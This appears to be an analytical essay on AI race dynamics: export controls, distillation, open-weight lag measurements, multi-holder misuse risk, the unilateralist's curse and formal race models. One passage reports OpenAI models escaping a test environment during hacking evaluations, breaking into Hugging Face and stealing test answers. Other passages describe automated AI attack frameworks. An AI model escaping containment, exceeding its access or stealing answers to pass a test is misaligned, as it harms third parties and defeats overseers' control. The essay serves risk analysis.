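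A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that offers Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed insiders, Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. According to the same report, the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027.

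If Moonshot released a new model every year instead of every six months, it would trail the leader by about three months more on average, even if each new model came as close to the leader as the last, because each would age longer before being replaced. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an analysis from late November, Ahmed (2026) warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Ahmed published this forecast when the rule was eight days old.

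US export controls are only one cause of the chip shortage. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* quotes the US commerce secretary as saying in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s, a more recent chip, to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them. Chinese startups also have less capital than their American competitors. These other factors make it hard to tell how much of the delay comes from export controls.

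In the long run, a chip shortage could either hinder or help Chinese AI development. If the best algorithms need very large training runs, the shortage will slow Chinese research as well as training. But it also gives companies a reason to develop methods that need less computing power and to buy domestic hardware. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Z.ai has already switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

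### Limits on copying and release

Some evidence suggests that limits on distillation work. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy, and insiders told Reuters that this slowed Moonshot and helped delay GLM-5.5 past its planned November release. Moonshot then switched to distilling models from Google and Meta. The protection therefore depends on the least guarded strong model, and a company that tightens its safeguards may mostly send copiers to a competitor.

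Coordination would help, and American companies have set up a joint mechanism against distillation, but each company sees only part of a campaign that uses several services. CNAS points out that cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to other developers' models and promise customers not to share their questions and answers with those developers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, other developers can distil them from that model without contacting an American company.

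People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and the White House called it an industrial-scale campaign in April 2026. Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique, as does Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

A developer can also hold a model back or give it only to selected users, which reduces what rivals can learn from its outputs and gives defenders time to prepare. In mid-2026 the US government briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Star (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* that the official Jacob Helberg explained this as a way to keep infrastructure safe. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026)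 reports that an export restriction halted Anthropic for two weeks before it received limited permission to release Mythos 5. As that title suggests, the usual objection is that such restrictions could help competitors, since restricting one developer keeps a capability scarce only until another releases something similar.

### The open-model letter of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier, turned these questions into a public dispute. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft had organised. It had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, and eventually more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed but Anthropic did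 not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The signatory companies argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, because intruders can breach it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add, in passages quoted by Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", whereas many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They defend distillation as an ordinary way to improve models. They accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, but want narrow legal and commercial remedies for it.

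Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do while keeping the model secret. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks with open models, but he thinks banning American businesses from using those models would not help, since businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He asks instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

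Anthropic's critics point to its commercial interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, who worries that scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that sell access to closed models lose customers to free ones. But many of the signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and several others build open models or sell services around them.

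Both sides want targeted measures against unlawful copying through distillation. They disagree more about what happens after a model is released. The signatories expect outside scrutiny to make open models safer. Scrutiny may well improve the next version, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and an attacker has no reason to install an update. Amodei's tests would come before release, when a developer can still keep the weights private. But he concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons built with AI.

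## How far behind the followers are

By most measures, the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The leading American companies are often only about two months apart, while Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. The premise that followers stay close to the leader therefore describes the present well. Whether they are catching up is less clear, because the answer depends on what researchers test and when.

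### Counting the months

Researchers usually measure a lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. For example, OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of its scores on January 20, 2025, so it was 4.3 months behind on those tests.

This method measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A leader deciding whether it can pause and still stay ahead needs to know instead how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which requires a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about five months behind the American frontier in July 2026. But past trends suggested that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced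 that April.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the model was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

Other groups have applied the same basic method to different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields. The forum study *How far behind are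 open models?* separated benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | Date | Tests | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Public and private tests in five fields | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
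| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

Epoch AI's general figures use a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up when its score is statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's. Epoch AI calculates that the May figure would be six months instead of four if the open model had to score higher. The same analysis found that open models were 8 points behind on the index on average. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

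People who run models at home are further behind than any of these figures suggest, because the best open models need several servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

### Why the figures differ

How far behind Kimi K3 appears depends on the test. When Moonshot announced the model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. When models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the strongest gained the ability to run arbitrary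 code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

General indexes also give different lags for Kimi K3. scaling01 calculated a lag of about 1.5 months on the main index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and a preliminary lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which favors Kimi K3. Epoch's index instead uses the scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

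CAISI uses a related method, borrowed from the scoring of exams:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A test that is easy for two models reveals little about the gap between them, because both will solve nearly every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

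Developers can also choose tests that favour their own models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro appeared about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure of eight months more believable.

The difference between public and private benchmarks probably has a similar cause. A developer may train on leaked test questions, or adjust a model until it does well on a public test. *How far behind are open models?* infers that open developers do this more, and that their lag on real work is larger still. But the study has only about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, and some of its errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can lower the score. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems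 in FrontierMath, which the study counts as private. The lag on private tests may therefore be somewhat less than 8 to 10 months.

Followers tend to be further behind on long tasks. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a single flaw. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks and more than seven on the network attack, which is above the top of AISI's range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. These results also don't show whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just the ability to follow a long plan.

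The amount of computation a model is given can matter more than the lag. A Lyptus Research study, described by The Decoder, measured models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can do would take a human. That length doubled every 5.7 months, and open models lagged by the same 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long. But raising the budget of GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens increased its task length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equal to about ten months of progress at the measured rate. An attacker with an older model could therefore outperform one with the newest model by spending more on computation.

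All these comparisons may miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement, according to scaling01, who suspects that American companies were holding back stronger models that summer. People who depend on downloadable models are therefore further behind the real frontier than the table suggests. The effect on competition between developers is less clear, because the followers may also have unreleased models.

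### The leading American laboratories

The pressure to race comes from the nearest competitor, which for a leading American company is usually another American company. Little separates these companies in Epoch AI's scores. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the highest score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice. On February 5, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with scores 0.6 points apart, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

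Applying the look-back method to the same scores gives lags of about two months for two models released in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was eight weeks behind, and Meta's Muse Spark was nine. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model at the time, was five months behind. Two months is much shorter than the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example of a tight race.

But public scores don't always show who is ahead. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it had already given selected users Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's best model that month scored 159. Anthropic appeared to be eight weeks behind when it may have been ahead. A competitor that knows this can't safely judge its lead from published results, and may assume it has less time than it does.

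Some American companies do fall behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found in July that Google was trailing the leading Chinese developers.

### The United States and China

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months over that period, and by seven months on average. That average is more than three times the recent gap between the leading American companies.

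Because China's strongest models are mostly open, the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are often measured on the same models. The two lags could quickly diverge if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. By Raschka's count, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December 2026, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without new Chinese releases, the open-weight frontier would eventually depend on developers like Amazon, and people who rely on downloads would fall further behind, even though China itself would be no further behind the United States.

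Forecasts of whether China will catch up are unreliable. When scaling01 extended the trends of July 2026, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's. The 11 months that China was projected to take to match Mythos Preview may also have been too long. By November 4, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the two indexes test different things, but it is a reason to doubt that the follower needs almost a year.

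### Whether the lag is changing

On general tests, the lag shows no steady trend. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but the first figure had an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the increase may not be real. The lag varies by more than a month between individual releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when released in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, according to Raschka.

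*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lagged least when R1 came out in January 2025 and have fallen further behind since. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They also warn against comparing models from different years on a fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what people wanted to measure when they made it. Open models may have become much more useful even as their lag on tests increased.

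The best evidence that followers are catching up comes from measurements of hacking ability. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026. But the open models in the 2026 comparison had only matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI was careful not to predict that open models would repeat them as quickly.

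At least one open model soon came close. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced with Mythos Preview five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's lag of six to seven months is not much longer. The rise from AISI's range to Barry's does not show a reversal, because the two used different tests.

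These measurements show that a lag of several months can persist for years while both leaders and followers improve greatly. They don't show that a slow takeoff keeps followers close, because they all come from a period of fairly gradual progress, and there is no fast takeoff to compare it with.

The same lag may now represent a larger difference in ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, above the earlier trend. That is about 15 points more than the best public score in April, less than seven months earlier, and a gain of that size would have taken roughly a year at the old rate. If the frontier keeps moving at this speed, a follower that stays four months behind will trail by about 9 points, compared with 5 at the old rate.

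## Why more holders mean more misuse and more accidents

If followers stay only months behind the leader, a dangerous capability may soon have many holders. The argument's third premise is that each holder adds to the risk of misuse and careless deployment. A short calculation shows how much their number could matter, though real holders don't fit its assumptions very well.

### The chance of at least one disaster

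Suppose each of n holders has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident, and suppose they act independently. All of them avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5%, the chance is 1.5% with 3 holders, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. Nobody knows the real value of p, so the table also gives the results for holders who are 10 and 100 times safer.

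| Yearly chance per holder | 3 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.005% | 0.015% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Extra years raise the risk in the same way as extra holders. If each holder has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year, 3 holders have a 14% chance of causing at least one within ten years, and 100 holders have a 78% chance within three. A slow takeoff can therefore raise the risk both by adding holders and by giving each of them more time.

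Some holders are more dangerous than others, which the calculation ignores. Suppose 99 out of 100 holders each have a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster and the last has a 40% chance. The total risk is 41%. Adding another 900 careful holders would raise it only to 46%, while removing the dangerous holder from the original 100 would cut it to 1%. The number of holders matters mainly because a larger group is more likely to include a dangerous one.

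Very few people have both the motive and the skill to cause a disaster. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale and one in 10,000 knows how. If the two are unrelated, one person in 10 billion has both, which is less than one person in a world of 8 billion. If AI gave everyone the skill, about 8,000 people would have both. The increase would be even larger if people who want mass death are now less likely than others to complete years of technical training.

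Holders who use the same model may also fail together. Suppose 1,000 holders run copies of one model, and a hidden flaw has a 0.5% chance of making every copy fail in the same year. The chance of any failure that year is then 0.5%, compared with 99% if each holder had a separate 0.5% risk, but all 1,000 copies would fail at once. The average number of failures per year is five in both cases. Society might recover from five separate accidents and learn from each, but not from 1,000 simultaneous ones. Shared failure matters more for accidents than for misuse, since criminals with the same model still make their own decisions.

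Better defence lowers p, and defenders can use the same models as attackers. But to keep the risk from 1,000 holders as low as the risk from 3, p would have to fall more than 300-fold, from 0.5% to 0.0015%.

### When the most optimistic holder decides

A holder with good intentions can still do great harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take some action alone, and each wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone. Because members misjudge the benefit, the one who overestimates it most may go ahead, which makes a harmful action too likely.

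For example, suppose five developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of similar models. On a scale where zero means no net effect, the true value of publishing is −1. The developers' estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.3 and +0.2, and their average of −0.9 is close to the true value. The four with negative estimates decide against publishing, but the fifth publishes, and the others can't undo it.

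In the mathematical version, each agent's estimate is the true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, the chance that at least one of N agents wrongly goes ahead with a harmful action is:

1 − F(−V)^N

This is the earlier formula with p as the chance of an honest mistake. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 29% with two agents, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. As the group grows, the average of its estimates tends to get closer to the truth but the highest estimate tends to get further from it, so a large group can judge a danger accurately on average and still be likely to cause it.

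Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A more disputed case is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and all four kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was preventing public scrutiny of nuclear policy.

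An agent can allow for the curse without consulting the others by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before it acts. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. This works if the agents know roughly how many others there are and all follow the same rule. But a company that would profit from a release has a reason to set its threshold lower. The model leaves out such motives, so it probably understates the problem for commercial developers.

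The curse can also affect attempts at restraint. If a pause in AI development works only when every leading developer takes part, the most sceptical one can make it fail by refusing to join.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends independent action and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Their model also implies that a larger group is more likely to include somebody who will take a beneficial action despite the caution of the rest. This is a good defence of most inventions and publications, because people can usually correct the bad ones. The defence is weaker for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since one irreversible mistake could outweigh many successes.

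### Easy mass destruction

In the unilateralist's curse, everyone means well. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what would happen if a technology gave ill-intentioned people the power to cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

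Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from its present condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting in secret, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require every country to cooperate. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

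Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. No single person could have destroyed civilisation, but Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for revenge or money, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen. In the n-holder calculation, p would be tiny, but n would be in the billions.

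A technology can be harder to use and still be a black ball if each use does more damage. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. If the result is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so groups willing to try have existed.

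Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Some of his black balls don't need many holders. For example, a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first could lead to disaster with only two holders. AI would fit his example of easy nuclear weapons if it let five semi-skilled people complete a project that now needs a skilled team and a laboratory.

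The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, he says that many people in technology believe in such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking, but that nobody has shown him data to support it. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. His demand for data is reasonable for harms that happen often, but it is harder to meet for a disaster that can happen only once.

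### Attacks with AI in 2026

There is now some evidence of a trend in hacking. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software frameworks that let an AI model carry out many steps of an attack by itself. Security testers developed these frameworks to find weaknesses so that the owners could fix them. Attackers run them on cheap open models or on closed models to which illegal resellers sell access, so they don't need to build a model or even pay the normal price for one.

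The NCSC does not consider the attacks novel, because they exploit familiar weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between two programs. But the frameworks are faster, cheaper and more persistent than human attackers. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

One framework, ARTEX, shows how little a developer can do to contain such a tool after releasing it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that ARTEX came out as open-source software in July and that criminals were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A survey of the internet between June and late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. ARTEX therefore kept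 spreading, although some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

On December 5 the FBI issued a wider warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (By executive order, US agencies now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The FBI said attackers had used ARTEX and similar frameworks since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. The frameworks automate most of the work, from exploring a network to taking data out of it, but people still choose the targets. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many attacks had occurred. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI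 tools against federal, state and local bodies.

Even companies that can watch how customers use their models may find it harder to recognise the most dangerous customers. Anthropic studied people who misused its models and found that the techniques they asked about were the best sign of how dangerous they were. As more attackers ask about the same techniques, Anthropic expects them to differ mainly in the software they build around the model to link the stages of an attack. A company that sees only the requests may miss much of that software.

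These attackers mostly use models well below the frontier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) suggests what they may have next. Zero Energy is the hardest company network that AISI has simulated, with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

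The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the public version's safeguards, so the test is a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers can do today. It is a better guide to what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model, whose safeguards they could remove. If open models stay four to seven months behind on hacking, one could match this result by the spring or summer of 2027.

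Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

### An accident at a leading developer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger research model. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its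 own and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests.

Nobody had asked the models to attack another company, and OpenAI had not released the stronger one to the public. Keeping a model private does not prevent every accident. OpenAI has more money and more experience with such systems than almost any other developer, but it failed to contain its models and was slow to realise what they had done. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

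The damage was limited, and one incident is not enough to estimate how often such failures happen. But it is a reason not to assume that p is close to zero for well-resourced developers. It is less clear how much additional holders would add to this kind of risk. They may have weaker security and less experience, but a leading developer tests the most capable systems first, before anyone knows how they behave, and followers can learn from accidents like this one if the leader discloses them.

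### Risk beyond existing tools

A common objection to the misuse argument is that only added risk should count. If a criminal could do the same damage with a search engine, a textbook or an older program, a new model has not made the world more dangerous, even if the criminal uses it. In the n-holder calculation, p should therefore be the amount the model adds to each holder's chance of causing a disaster, rather than the total chance.

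The principle is sound, but the answer depends on what a model is compared with. Suppose ten open models come out one after another, and each lets attackers succeed 10% more often than the one before it did. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little to what is already available, but together the ten releases make successful attacks 2.6 times as common.

The NCSC's findings on hacking partly support the objection. It said that the new tools don't let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach. Its paper *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Attacks that take less effort add risk even when the methods are old, because an attacker can try many more targets, including some that were not worth a person's time before.

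AI may also allow less skilled people to carry out attacks that once required experts. The law firm Mishcon, summarising Anthropic's data, reports signs that AI has helped attackers who would previously have counted as unskilled to perform like much more capable ones. This is compatible with the NCSC's view, since an attack familiar to security experts can still be new to the person carrying it out. However, Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers may escape its notice by using open models.

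The size of the increase in total harm is less certain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Some of these may have replaced attacks that the same criminals would have made by hand.

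The comparison also matters for deciding which models to restrict. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. If closed models already give such groups the help they need, an open model of similar ability adds little risk until closed models get better at refusing these requests.

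The rise in hacking is poor evidence about biological attacks. A hacker can do almost everything on a computer and try again within seconds. Someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. AI could add a great deal of risk if most would-be attackers mainly lack good instructions, but it may add little if they mainly lack practical skill. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect AI to remove such obstacles, so that one motivated person could do what once took a team of experts with significant resources.

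GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, which shows that its safeguards are weak but not that its answers would help a beginner succeed. A better test of whether they would help is to give similar groups of beginners the same harmless laboratory task, let only some of the groups use AI, and compare how many people finish it.

A small added risk could matter more in biology than in hacking, because a single successful biological attack could do so much harm. If AI added one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, expected deaths would rise by 1,000 a year. Such attacks would still be rare, so many years without one would not show that the added risk was zero.

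## Models of how close races weaken caution

The fourth premise is that developers with close rivals cut back on caution. This can happen even if every developer fears a disaster and judges its own interests correctly, because a careful developer may lose to a less careful one. Several groups have modeled such races mathematically. In most of their models, caution depends on both how close a developer's rivals are and how much it gains by being first. A slow takeoff may change both factors.

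### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

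The range of capability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, whatever the value of µ. If µ is 10, this seldom changes the winner, but if µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes full ones.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes success less likely by ε, an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

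se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the result is above 1, teams take full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. A team with many rivals will probably lose no matter what it does, so it has less reason to worry about how safe its AI would be if it won.

The calculation changes if every team knows every capability. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must set its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

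s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can go no higher than a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader takes 30% of full precautions and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Only the second team constrains the leader, so adding weaker teams would make no difference. More teams still raise the average risk, because the best two of a larger group tend to be closer together. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1).

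In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability c then chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of a disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
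| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

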